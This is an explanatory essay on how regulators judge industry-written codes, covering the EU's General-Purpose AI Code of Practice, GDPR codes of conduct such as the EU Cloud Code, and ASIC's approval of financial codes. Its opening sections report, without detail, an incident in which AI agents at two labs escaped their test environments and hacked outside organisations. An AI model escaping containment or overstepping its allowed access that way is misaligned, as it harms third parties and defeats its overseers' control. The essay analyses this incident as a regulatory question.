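# How regulators judge whether an industry-written code satisfies a statutory duty

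## What is a regulator judging when it assesses an industry code?

Many laws state a duty (the statutory duty) in general terms and leave the detail to an industry code, which the regulator does not write. The code is a set of written commitments or technical rules for meeting the duty, and may come from a trade association, a standards committee or a panel of experts. Before firms can rely on the code, a regulator normally has to make an adequacy assessment, which is a decision about whether the code's text is good enough for the duty. Regulators make these assessments in data protection, finance, product safety and online safety, and since 2025 the European Union has also made them for artificial intelligence.

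Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm that arise from such models. It adds a few lines on model evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity. It does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain when a company releases a model, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. To the extent that anyone has written down the answers, they are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies join by signing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed the code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating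 compliance.

In summer 2026, a year after that approval, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission itself has said only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. We can't tell from the incidents alone whether the regulators approved a bad code, because a finding of adequacy answers only one of the questions people ask about a code.

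### Why legislators leave the detail to codes

The obvious reason is expertise. Few civil servants have tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of the people who have done so work for the companies that build them.

A code is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters when technology changes quickly. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes how European lawmakers, who had often dismissed self-regulation as a poor substitute for hard law, came to accept it. Digital technology was changing too fast for the old approach, and consumer law had shown that a code could be backed by regulation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, plans to review the general-purpose AI code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

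Acceptance by firms also matters. Firms that helped to shape a rule have less ground to call it unworkable, and a voluntary code depends entirely on their consent. The EU did rather well in this respect. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code.

According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the legislature inserted the rules on general-purpose models at the last minute and had little time to find agreement among member states, so it left much of the content to later documents. If that is right, the code settles questions that legislators could not, and whoever approves it is approving policy choices as well as technical ones.

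Delegating the drafting can weaken a code, because an industry has a strong incentive to write light obligations for itself, and a voluntary code has to be light enough for firms to sign. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, faced this problem in 2023, when it refused to register two draft codes. One covered apps, websites and file storage services such as iCloud, and the other covered dating sites, online games and instant messaging. eSafety (2023) said it refused them because they failed to provide "appropriate community safeguards", which the law requires for registration.

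Capture is harder to spot, since the drafters or the regulator may come to see the problem as the industry does without anyone acting in bad faith. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency elements from the code, and that weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation had got into the final text. A late change may have good technical grounds, but outsiders who see only the finished text have little means of telling a sensible correction from a concession.

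Approval can also give false assurance to people who never read the code. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial conduct regulator, found some uncertainty about what approval means when it consulted on its guide, *Codes of conduct for the financial services and credit sectors* (2025). Some respondents wanted ASIC to clarify that approval signals more than general confidence in a code, and that consumers can rely on and enforce their rights under it (ASIC, 2025). If professionals need that clarified, ordinary bank customers are unlikely to know what approval means.

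The consequences of refusing a code also put pressure on the regulator. eSafety may write its own binding standard only after it has found an industry draft inadequate, and it must then do the drafting itself. The European Commission may likewise set common rules if a code proves inadequate. It issued its opinion on the general-purpose AI code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, so a refusal would have left developers with duties but no agreed way to meet them.

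### Coverage, adherence and effect

When people ask whether a code is good, they may be asking about its text, the firms that signed it, or outcomes in the world.

Coverage is whether the text of the code deals with everything the duty requires and asks enough of signatories. A regulator can assess this by gap analysis, an item-by-item comparison of the duty with the code, which takes the two documents and a good knowledge of the field. Judging whether the code asks enough is the harder part. For example, a chapter headed "cybersecurity" covers very little if the signatory promises only to give cybersecurity due consideration.

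Signatories adhere to a code when they do what it requires. Evidence of adherence comes from records, audits, interviews and inspections, and some regimes assign the checking to an independent monitoring body. A regulator cannot observe adherence to a new code, because nobody has yet had the chance to follow or break it. At most, it can assess whether the code includes procedures that would reveal breaches.

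Effect means the reduction in harm, if any, from following the code. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That is hard in any field, and harder where the harm is a rare disaster that may never have occurred.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the agents' escape from their test environments could have had any of three causes. If the code has no adequate measure for agents under internal test, the problem is coverage, and the remedy is to rewrite the code. If the code has such a measure but the companies neglected it, the problem is adherence, and the remedy is to penalise the companies. If the companies did everything the code asks and the agents still escaped, the measures do not work well enough, and the remedy is to find better safeguards.

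Another possibility is that the duty does not cover the incident at all. The AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it applies to events inside a company's own tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question about the Act's scope. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that may stem from a model's "development", and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The regulator therefore has to decide how far the duty extends before it begins a gap analysis, because until then it has nothing firm to compare the code with.

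Legislation does not always separate the questions a regulator might ask about a code, and the AI Act uses the word "adequate" for two different tests. For the general-purpose AI code, the Commission must assess whether the text covers the obligations in the Act, and must separately monitor whether the code achieves its objectives. For codes on labelling AI-generated content, the test is whether adherence "is adequate to ensure compliance", which is a stronger claim to certify. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* records that the Commission and the AI Board reached a favourable conclusion on a labelling code on 8 and 9 July 2026. Both codes are now described as "adequate", although neither test directly measures whether harm will fall.

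### What a favourable decision changes

A regulator's approval can have several legal effects, and a single code may have more than one of them.

- It can create a presumption of conformity: whoever follows the text counts as meeting the requirements it covers, unless someone shows the contrary. A toy maker gets this benefit by following a European toy safety standard whose reference the Commission has published.
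- It can make the code a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories of the general-purpose AI code may rely on it for this purpose, while xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.
- Adherence can become a factor in enforcement. EU data protection authorities take a firm's adherence to an approved code into account when they decide whether to fine it and how much.
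- The code can itself become binding. Once eSafety registers an online safety code in Australia, breaches can bring fines of up to A$49.5 million.

Adherence to the general-purpose AI code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but it does not create a presumption of compliance. The difference is easy to miss, and MediaLaws, for example, wrongly describes adherence as granting a presumption. Article 55 reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support EU law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models and concludes that the code "cannot discharge a duty". The code's own statement of objectives, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive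 evidence of compliance". A signatory still has to show that it complies, though it can do so by a route that the regulator has accepted in advance.

The stronger a code's legal effect, the more harm a mistaken approval can do. Suppose a code omits a serious risk and the regulator fails to notice. If adherence is only a factor in setting fines, the regulator can still find a breach, and the firm gains at most some undeserved leniency. If the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, the regulator can still reject the firm's claim to have complied, but it will have to explain why following a code it had called adequate was not enough. If following the code creates a presumption of conformity, the burden shifts to the regulator to prove that a firm that followed it still fell short. If the code is binding, the omission becomes part of the rules for a whole sector. A regulator should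 therefore want more evidence and more independent scrutiny before it grants a presumption or turns a draft into law than before it decides what to count in a firm's favour.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to remove the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, a formal legal instrument that would have given a code general validity across the EU. According to Recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

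Australia fits the pattern less well. Its parliament can disallow a standard that eSafety writes, but eSafety explains that a code drafted by industry and registered by eSafety does not go through this scrutiny, even though both are enforceable. The main check on a code is therefore eSafety's own assessment.

A code can also have more influence in practice than its formal status implies. The Commission has announced that, for signatories of the general-purpose AI code, it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Supervisors who look mainly at adherence are likely to overlook whatever the code leaves out. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the code, which makes it a benchmark for them too. This seems a good reason to assess the code more strictly than its modest legal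 effect would require.

### Who writes the code

"Industry-written" describes some of these texts better than others. It fits the Australian online safety codes well, since a steering group of trade associations developed them on behalf of companies like Google and Microsoft. Harmonised standards come from technical committees, where company engineers sit beside other interested parties. The general-purpose AI code is the furthest from industry, since thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code partly because they had no financial interests at stake.

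Companies can still influence a text they do not write. MediaLaws complains that AI providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and the AI Office, to which civil society organisations and academics were not invited. Ordinary working group members could answer polls and questionnaires, submit questions, or seek one of ten speaking slots at a meeting.

An assessor should look for different problems depending on who wrote the code. If a trade association drafted it, the assessor should look for commitments that are missing or too weak to have any effect. If the regulator chose the drafters and supported their work, it is also judging a process it ran, and most institutions are reluctant to fail their own projects. A second opinion from a body such as the AI Board helps, provided its members know enough to disagree with the regulator.

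| Regime | Author | Decision-maker | Legal test | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection codes | Associations of firms that handle personal data | Data protection authority | The code complies with the law and provides sufficient appropriate safeguards | Helps to show compliance; a factor in fines |
| Australian financial services codes | Usually an industry association | ASIC | Approval is appropriate, considering among other things whether the applicant can make firms comply | Official approval; penalties for breach of provisions that ASIC makes enforceable |
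| EU harmonised standards | Committees of European standards organisations | European Commission | The standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover | Presumption of conformity |
| Australian online safety codes | Trade associations | eSafety Commissioner | Appropriate community safeguards | Binding on the sector |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Independent experts | European Commission, with the AI Board's opinion | The code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 | Recognised way to demonstrate compliance |

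The decision-maker in the last row changed in July 2026. When the general-purpose AI code first came up for assessment, the AI Office and the AI Board were jointly responsible under the Act. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission is responsible and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

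## How do data protection authorities approve codes of conduct?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires organisations to take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data. What is appropriate for a hospital may be excessive for a shoe shop. Article 40 lets an association representing a sector write a code for its members. The association, known as the code owner, submits its draft to a national data protection authority. The authority gives an opinion on whether the draft complies with the GDPR, and approves the draft if it provides "sufficient appropriate safeguards".

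Under Article 41, a code must name a body to monitor adherence, unless it covers only public authorities. The data protection authority must accredit that body by confirming that it is fit to monitor this particular code. Firms choose whether to join, but an approved code binds those that do, according to *Certifications and codes of conduct* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

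A data protection authority decides whether to approve the code and whether to accredit the body that will monitor compliance with it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gives instructions for both decisions in its *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019).

### Getting a draft admitted

Before an authority studies a draft code in depth, it checks that the submission meets some entry conditions. The code owner must send an explanatory statement covering the code's purpose, scope and how it will help firms apply the GDPR. Supporting documents might include membership figures or research showing a need for the code.

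The owner must also show that it represents the sector. It can do this with the number or percentage of relevant firms that might join, or with its own experience of the sector and how its firms use data. The draft must define which uses of data, kinds of firm and countries it covers. It must also identify the monitoring body and propose a way to monitor compliance. The owner must confirm that the draft is consistent with relevant national law.

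The condition on consultation is less strict. Owners have to describe whom they consulted, including their members and, where feasible, the people whose data the firms hold (data subjects) or groups that represent them. If consulting data subjects or their representatives wasn't feasible, the owner has to explain why. With a plausible enough explanation, an owner could presumably get a draft admitted without comments from anyone outside the industry.

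If a draft fails at this stage, the authority gives its reasons in writing and the owner must make a new submission. The EDPB expects most of these refusals to concern procedure rather than the code's substance.

### The five criteria

After admitting a draft code, the authority assesses its content against five criteria. The code's owner must show that it meets each one.

The code must meet a particular need. Its owner has to set out the sector's data protection problems and show that the proposed solutions will benefit data subjects as well as members. For example, the EDPB says that a code for systems that detect consumer credit risks could ensure that the data are accurate and that firms use them only to protect credit.

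A code must also make the GDPR easier to apply. Code owners can help by using terms and definitions familiar to the trade, and by matching the strictness of each obligation to the risks in the sector. A code on direct marketing might include examples of acceptable terms and conditions for using people's data.

The third criterion, that the code must specify how the GDPR applies, overlaps with this but is more demanding. The EDPB wants rules that are "unambiguous, concrete, attainable and enforceable (testable)". A code that only restates the law therefore fails, and the EDPB notes that the unsuccessful drafts its predecessor received regularly restated the law. If the law requires appropriate security and the code tells members to have appropriate security, the code does not help a firm that is unsure what to do, and it gives an auditor nothing definite to check. A rule that members must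 delete a former customer's data within 30 days, for example, would help both.

The EDPB wants a code's standards to be "attainable", meaning realistic for all of the code's members, so the abilities of the least capable member can partly limit how strict the rules are.

Article 40 itself sets the test of sufficient safeguards. The code's owner must provide "clear evidence" that the code will mitigate the risks to individuals, and the authority should expect more of a code that deals with children's data, health data or large-scale profiling. The EDPB does not define "clear evidence". It does not ask for a pilot or any measurement of harm before and after firms adopt the code, so in practice the authority has to judge from documents whether the safeguards are likely to work.

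Finally, the code needs effective monitoring, and an authority should refuse even a well-drafted code if members' breaches would go undetected. Audits, regular reports, a complaints procedure and penalties for breaches all count towards effective monitoring. The code's owner must explain why its proposals are suitable and feasible.

None of these criteria requires a code to cover the whole of the GDPR. A group of charities could seek approval for rules on fairness and transparency alone. A narrow code must make clear to data subjects that a firm can follow it and still break other parts of the law. The authority judges a code's coverage against the scope its owner chose, so an owner can leave out the uses of data that worry people most and still satisfy the criteria, provided it is open about the omission and can show a need for what the code does cover.

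### Codes that cover several countries

For a code that covers several countries, the owner chooses one national authority to lead the assessment. The EDPB suggests considering factors such as where the sector is most concentrated, where most of the affected people are, and where the owner or the monitoring body has its headquarters. These factors are not binding or ranked. An owner could use this freedom to look for a sympathetic authority, although the other authorities get several chances to object.

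The procedure, as the EDPB sets it out, runs as follows:

1. The lead authority tells all the other authorities about the draft and checks the entry conditions. If the draft passes, it asks for volunteers to act as co-reviewers. The request stays open for ten working days. There are normally two co-reviewers if the code concerns 14 or more countries, and one or two otherwise.
2. The co-reviewers have 30 days to comment on the content.
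3. The lead authority decides whether it wants to approve the code. If it does not, the process ends there.
4. If it does, it circulates a draft approval to the authorities concerned, which have 30 days to respond.
5. The EDPB gives an opinion on the draft approval. It has eight weeks from the date when the file is complete, and can take six more if the matter is complex.
6. The lead authority decides whether to keep or amend its draft decision. If it disagrees with the EDPB's opinion, a further procedure for settling disputes applies.

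The European Commission may then give the code general validity throughout the EU.

The stages with deadlines add up to four to six months. But the lead authority's own assessment, the stage that takes the most work, has no deadline. The EDPB asks only that the authority decide "within a reasonable period of time".

### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

In May 2021 the EDPB gave its first two opinions on codes covering several countries (EDPB, 2021). Both codes were for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The Belgian authority took the lead on the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which had the broader scope.

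Data protection authorities had objected to the code before that. Privacy Company's *New EU Code of Conduct for cloud providers*, a critical account by a privacy consultancy, traces the code back to 2012, when the European Commission promised one for the following year. In 2015 the authorities issued a scathing opinion on a draft. They wanted it to be clear whether a cloud provider was acting as a processor, which handles data on its customer's instructions, or as a controller, which decides for itself what to do with the data. They also objected that the draft did not interpret the concepts of personal data and anonymisation. In 2018 they still saw no added value in the code. They complained that the providers had put too much effort into explaining what they were not responsible for, and that it was unclear which data the code covered.

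The version the EDPB reviewed in 2021 was more concrete. In its *Opinion 16/2021 on the draft decision of the Belgian Supervisory Authority* (2021), the EDPB looked at whether the code owner, a Belgian non-profit called Scope Europe, represented the sector, what the code covered, whether its rules were binding and specific, and how monitoring and sanctions would work. On representation, it noted that cloud providers, customers, technical and legal experts and public administrations had helped to develop the early text. It did not specifically mention data subjects or groups that represent them.

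The EDPB particularly welcomed the code's "controls catalogue", which breaks each requirement into items that an auditor can check and links the requirement to the relevant provisions of the GDPR and to international standards. An assessor can use these links to start a gap analysis. However, because the links start from the code's requirements, the catalogue omits any GDPR provision that no requirement addresses.

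The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 05/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) gives more detail on what the code adds to the law. Every member must have a point of contact for data protection, even if the GDPR does not require it to appoint a data protection officer. Members must also meet security objectives that draw on recognised standards such as ISO 27001. A member can use different security measures from those in the standards, but must give the monitoring body reasons and evidence that they are an adequate replacement. This seems a sensible way to keep a code flexible without leaving firms to decide for themselves which measures are adequate.

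The regulators gave less reasoning on safeguards. As examples of sufficient safeguards, the EDPB cited the code's use of the GDPR's terminology and data subjects' ability to complain. The Belgian authority reported finding no provision that could undermine the GDPR's protection. It also noted that customers could audit a provider at any time, and that complaints were normally free and could be anonymous. These are real protections, but it is much easier to find that a code does not lower the level of protection than to find that it reduces the risk.

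Neither authority published a list of the edits it had asked for, but comparing the final text with the objections of 2015 and 2018 suggests what changed. The final text addresses the complaint about added value with specific requirements that auditors can check. It addresses the complaint about the provider's role by limiting the code to cases where the provider acts as a processor.

Privacy Company thinks this avoided the main problem. When someone opens, edits or sends a file, the provider logs the event, and many providers regard themselves as controllers of these logs and use them for their own commercial purposes. The code has no rules about that. Privacy Company calls the result "a farce" and an example of how self-regulation fails when a few large firms dominate a market.

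I would not call the approval a mistake on this ground alone.

The authorities had to decide whether the code dealt properly with the issues within its stated scope, and Privacy Company objects that this scope was too narrow. However, the first criterion requires a code to address the sector's problems, and the authorities could have used it to press for a wider scope.

According to Privacy Company, the whole process took nine years, but the last stage was quick. The EDPB declared the file complete on 31 March 2021 and adopted its opinion on 19 May, and the Belgian authority approved the code the next day. Most of the nine years evidently went on producing a draft that the authorities would accept.

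The other code came from CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers, and the French authority took the lead. It covers only infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage, whereas the EU Cloud Code also covers software and development platforms. Computer Weekly reports that David Stevens, then chairman of the Belgian authority, cited this broader scope as one of the main arguments for the EU Cloud Code. The EDPB's public register, *Codes of conduct*, lists three outside organisations that monitor the CISPE code (EY CertifyPoint, the French testing laboratory LNE and Bureau Veritas Italia), but only Scope Europe, which is also the code owner, for the EU Cloud Code.

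### How authorities vet a monitoring body

A monitoring body plays a similar role to the independent code administrators in finance. The EDPB sets eight requirements for accreditation: independence, no conflicts of interest, expertise, established procedures, transparent handling of complaints, communication with the authority, review mechanisms and a legal status that allows the body to be fined. The body can be a department or committee of the code owner if it has separate staff and management and takes no instructions from the owner.

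Each authority turns these requirements into detailed rules, on which the EDPB gives an opinion. The EDPB's *Opinion 9/2019 on the Austrian data protection supervisory authority draft accreditation requirements* (2019) shows why this review is useful, since the Austrian draft had no rules on conflicts of interest. The EDPB also recommended that Austria test independence in four areas: legal form and decision-making, finance, organisation, and accountability. On finance, it said that a monitoring body is not independent if a member under investigation can stop paying it to avoid a penalty. On expertise, Austria proposed requiring excellent knowledge of data protection and either a relevant degree or at least five years of relevant experience.

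Scope Europe's independence was hard to establish because it would monitor compliance with its own code and be funded by fees from the firms it monitored. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 06/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) sets out the evidence that persuaded the authority. No member of the code was a shareholder in Scope Europe. Members' contracts had notice periods, so they could not threaten to leave at once. They paid according to a common price list, and in advance for some services. Staff could not work for a member at the same time, and anyone who had previously worked for one could not assess it for three years. Nobody could both assess a service and handle complaints about it. To judge expertise, the authority looked at the staff's qualifications and experience in data protection law, auditing and IT security.

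These are good rules, but meeting them shows only that the organisation has suitable people and has removed the more obvious ways of putting pressure on them. The authority can learn only later whether the organisation will penalise a large member whose fees it needs. Scope Europe must send the authority an annual report with the number of complaints and an overview of relevant decisions, and must report any action against a member without undue delay. The authority can withdraw the accreditation if Scope Europe no longer meets the requirements.

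Monitoring consists of an initial assessment of each cloud service, at least one check a year on a random sample of controls, and extra checks after complaints, negative press reports or significant changes to the service. Providers choose between three levels of evidence. At level 1, the provider documents its own measures and Scope Europe verifies them. At level 2, independent certificates or audits support part of the evidence, and at level 3 they cover every control. The Belgian Data Protection Authority accepted level 1 so that small providers without a budget for outside audits could join. A public mark shows customers which level a service has reached. If a service breaks the code, the penalties range from a private reprimand to permanent exclusion.

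### How many codes there are, and why so few

Nobody seems to publish an accurate total of approved codes. The EDPB register had 39 entries in summer 2026, but some are accreditation requirements and one German code appears twice. A map in CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026) shows 21 codes as of April 2026 but omits several in the register, including those for Austrian internet providers and Danish parish councils. Together the two sources name at least 27 codes. Eight years after the GDPR began to apply, only three codes appear to cover more than one country: the two cloud codes and a code for companies that provide services to clinical trials, on which EDPB (2024) gave its opinion.

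DIGITALEUROPE (2019), which represents technology companies, argued that the EDPB's draft guidelines added redundant layers to the GDPR's relatively lean procedure and would inhibit the approval of EU-wide codes. Scope Europe and its German parent organisation, SRIW, viewed the draft more favourably, but in *EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines* (2019) they objected to obligations that went beyond the GDPR, such as requiring code owners to list every authority concerned and confirm that the code complied with national law. They argued that joining a code already exposes a firm to penalties from a second body, and that further burdens might deter firms from joining.

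The EDPB kept both of those obligations in the final guidelines. It came closest to responding on delay in a passage that places much of the responsibility on code owners. They should talk to the authority before they submit a draft, have someone available to answer questions, and not use the approval stage to keep sending in amendments. Authorities should keep owners informed of progress and likely timing.

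Both sides have a point. There are few EU-wide codes, as DIGITALEUROPE predicted, although many sectors operate under national rules and may never have wanted one. The history of the EU Cloud Code supports the authorities, because a faster procedure in 2015 or 2018 would have led them either to refuse the code or to approve a version they considered of little use.

A national code can move faster once it is ready. The Alliance du Commerce, a French retail association, submitted a code for clothing and similar shops on 1 December 2025, and CNIL approved it ten weeks later in *Délibération n° 2026-013 du 12 février 2026* (2026). The monitoring body, AFNOR Certification, applied for accreditation in March, and CNIL granted it for five years in May in *Délibération n° 2026-053 du 5 mai 2026* (2026). However, the approval decision is only about two pages long. It deals with most of the requirements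 in a sentence or two each and doesn't describe the evidence, so a shopper or rival retailer would learn very little about why CNIL found the safeguards sufficient.

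## How do financial regulators judge industry codes and rules?

The GDPR gives data protection authorities a detailed law to compare a code with. Financial regulators often have less detailed law to work from, because many of the codes they assess deal with conduct that no detailed rule covers. ASIC, the Australian regulator, therefore spends much of its assessment on whether anyone can make firms keep the promises in the code.

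### ASIC's three layers of criteria

ASIC explains its approach in Regulatory Guide 183, which it reissued in December 2025. ASIC cannot order an industry to write a code or make the code's owner, usually a trade association, submit one for approval. If the owner applies, ASIC assesses the code against three sets of criteria.

ASIC must refuse a code that fails either of two statutory threshold criteria. First, where a code is inconsistent with financial services law, it must be stricter than the law and better for consumers, and it must not stop firms from obeying the law. For example, if a statute gave banks 30 days to answer a complaint, a code could promise an answer within 21 days but not within 45. Second, any provisions that ASIC could enforce in court must be legally effective, and the applicant must have agreed to them.

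The evaluative criteria are also statutory, but ASIC weighs them together. It considers whether the code is enforceable against subscribing firms, whether the applicant has effective systems for monitoring compliance and publishing the results, and whether the applicant keeps an accurate public list of subscribers. A code can be somewhat weak on one criterion and still pass if ASIC is satisfied that approval is appropriate on balance.

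ASIC added the remaining criteria itself. A code should be a body of rules, not a guideline on a single issue. It should use plain language and exceed or clarify existing legal requirements. If the code has operated for more than five years, ASIC wants an independent review before it will consider the application. A code that replaces an approved one should not reduce consumers' benefits overall or weaken enforcement. ASIC says it is "less likely" to approve a code that does not adequately address these points, but it has not said it will refuse one.

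The statutory criteria have little to do with the quality of a code's commitments. Apart from the rule on inconsistency, an industry could satisfy them with trivial commitments, provided it policed them well. ASIC's own requirement that a code exceed or clarify the law mostly fixes this problem, but it is only one factor in the decision.

ASIC does not certify that a code satisfies any particular statutory duty. A code may deal only with problems that legislation does not address, and nothing in the guide provides that a bank following an approved code has complied with the law. When ASIC consulted on the guide, some respondents wanted every code to fill gaps in legislation, improve on it and clarify it. ASIC decided to require at least one of these, and preferably more, because requiring all three could exclude beneficial codes.

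### What the applicant has to prove

The burden of proof is on the applicant. ASIC does not have to show that a code is deficient in order to refuse it.

The application should include a table explaining how the code meets each criterion, the history of the code's operation, samples of the contracts that subscribers sign, and details of the resources the code's administrator will have. The code's owner should also explain why it rejected any recommendation from the independent review. These explanations are probably the most useful part of the application, because they show ASIC where the industry and an outside reviewer disagreed. ASIC also reads the documents behind the code, such as the procedures for handling breaches, because weak procedures can undermine the code's promises.

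ASIC treats enforceability as "a central consideration" and is "substantially more likely" to approve a code with several robust ways of enforcing it. Subscribers should sign a contract, usually with an independent administrator, that commits them to the code. The administrator needs enough money to do its job and a governing body that the industry does not control, for example one with an independent chair and a balance of industry and consumer representatives. It must be able to order a firm to correct a breach and to impose sanctions, which might range from a formal warning to a fine or expulsion from the industry association.

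Customers should be able to enforce the code too, through the firm's own complaints process and then an external disputes scheme. ASIC strongly encourages firms to write the code into their contracts with customers, so that customers can sue for breaches. Some respondents wanted this to be compulsory, but ASIC replied that it has no power to require it.

Someone independent has to check compliance, as with the monitoring bodies in data protection. The results should be published at least once a year. If the administrator relies on firms to report their own breaches, ASIC suggests checks such as having researchers pose as customers. Anyone should be able to complain to the administrator, because a consumer group may notice a pattern that an individual customer would miss.

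The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) resolves customers' disputes with financial firms, and a separate team within it supports the committees that oversee five industry codes. In *ASIC Regulatory Guide 183*, its submission on the draft guide, AFCA recommended that ASIC also consider whether a code's sanctions would be commercially significant for a subscriber. The final guide calls for appropriate sanctions that deter breaches but does not include AFCA's test. That seems a pity, since a fine large enough to deter a small lender may not deter a large bank.

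### Provisions that ASIC can enforce itself

An approved code may contain "enforceable code provisions". A firm that breaches one breaks the law, so ASIC can seek a financial penalty in court and customers who suffer damage can sue. To qualify, a provision must be a commitment to a person about dealings with that person, and a breach must be likely to cause them significant and direct detriment. Vague or aspirational commitments may not qualify.

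When ASIC issued the guide in December 2025, no approved code contained a single enforceable provision.

As a result, ASIC could not take a bank to court just for breaching the Banking Code of Practice, which AFCA said was the only code ASIC had approved at the time. ASIC could still act if the same conduct broke a statute, or if a bank falsely claimed to comply with the code. Otherwise it had to leave enforcement to the code's administrator and customers. ASIC may also have learned less about breaches, because firms may have to report breaches of enforceable provisions to it, but a breach of any other provision in an approved code is not reportable in its own right. ASIC relies on the administrator to tell it about serious and systemic problems.

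The rules for creating enforceable code provisions help to explain why there were none. The code's owner must propose them, and both the owner and ASIC must agree, so a trade association has to propose provisions that expose its own members to penalties. The Australian Banking Association agreed in its *ABA Response to BCOP Review* (2022) that provisions "already enforceable at law" should not become enforceable code provisions. An independent reviewer had identified two candidates in the Banking Code. According to the *ABA submission to CP 373*, the association aligned one with the Corporations Act and rejected the other, which concerned banks' systems and processes, because existing law adequately covered it.

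This position is reasonable for any one provision, but it leaves very few provisions to make enforceable. Those that repeat the law do not need to be enforceable, and the industry has little reason to offer enforceability for those that go further than the law. One respondent asked ASIC to require enforceable provisions in the areas where consumers suffer the most harm. ASIC said it couldn't, because the applicant has to agree. ASIC will not usually refuse a code just because it has no enforceable provisions.

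AFCA is less concerned about this. It argues that stakeholders' confidence comes from the enforceability of the code as a whole, and that enforceable provisions are only one part of it. That is fair if the code's administrator is strong, but it makes the administrator's independence and funding even more important.

### When can an industry delete a promise?

Code owners sometimes want to remove a provision because a statute now covers the same matter. This can make a code shorter and clearer, but AFCA warned that owners might also cite "simplification" or reducing "duplication" to justify reducing protections.

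If the owner of an approved code wants to delete a provision because it duplicates the law, ASIC requires the owner to show that the law at least matches the provision in the obligation it imposes, the firms it binds, the people it benefits, and the remedies and sanctions for a breach.

Suppose that banks promise, in an industry code, to give individuals and small businesses 30 days' written notice before raising an account fee, and to refund any increase charged without notice. Parliament then passes a law that requires every bank to give individuals the same notice or be fined. The bankers' association applies to delete the notice and refund provision from the code.

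| | Code provision | New law | Is the law the same or greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 30 days' written notice | 30 days' written notice | Yes |
| Firms bound | Banks that subscribe | All banks | Yes |
| People who benefit | Individuals and small businesses | Individuals | No |
| Remedies and sanctions | Refund to the customer, and sanctions by the administrator | Fine paid to the state | No |

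The new law has to match the code in all four respects, so binding every bank does not make up for leaving out small businesses, although the association could fairly say that it makes the law tougher. The association would have to keep the provision, or perhaps cut it back to the parts that the law does not cover.

Remedies are the hardest to compare, and ASIC does not explain how to rank a refund against a fine. The table lists the fine as a failure because it would not refund a customer who had paid the extra fee.

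A code owner may be able to avoid the test, since it applies only when the owner justifies a deletion on the grounds of duplication. The owner could give another reason and argue that the new code does not reduce consumers' benefits overall. Some respondents wanted ASIC to rule out any reduction in consumers' rights, while others thought a reduction might sometimes be necessary. ASIC kept the test of overall benefit. Codes need some room to change, but this test leaves ASIC to weigh one group's gains against another's losses without a stated method.

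Before ASIC issued the current guide, it had to deal with the bankers' association's proposal to remove provisions from the Banking Code as restatements of the law. The consultation paper, ASIC (2023), had a section on these provisions. ASIC's *CP 373 Proposed changes to the Banking Code of Practice* shows that the regulator also published a comparison of the current and proposed provisions, and received 16 submissions. When it approved the code in 2024, ASIC reported that the association had agreed to address critical gaps and retain key protections. MPA's *The new code will commence from February 28, 2025* mentions one retained protection, a duty to treat consumer borrowers and their guarantors with the care and skill of "a diligent and prudent banker". The association also widened its definition of a small business, which made another 10,000 businesses eligible for protection.

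ASIC cannot dictate a code's content, but it has considerable influence over it because the code's owner wants approval. Other people, however, did much of the work of finding the problems. In a statement published by the Financial Rights Legal Centre, a consumer advocate described four years of multiple submissions and dozens of consultations, largely to keep protections that consumers already had. A regulator that depends on such objections will miss deleted protections in fields where no well-organised group is reading the drafts.

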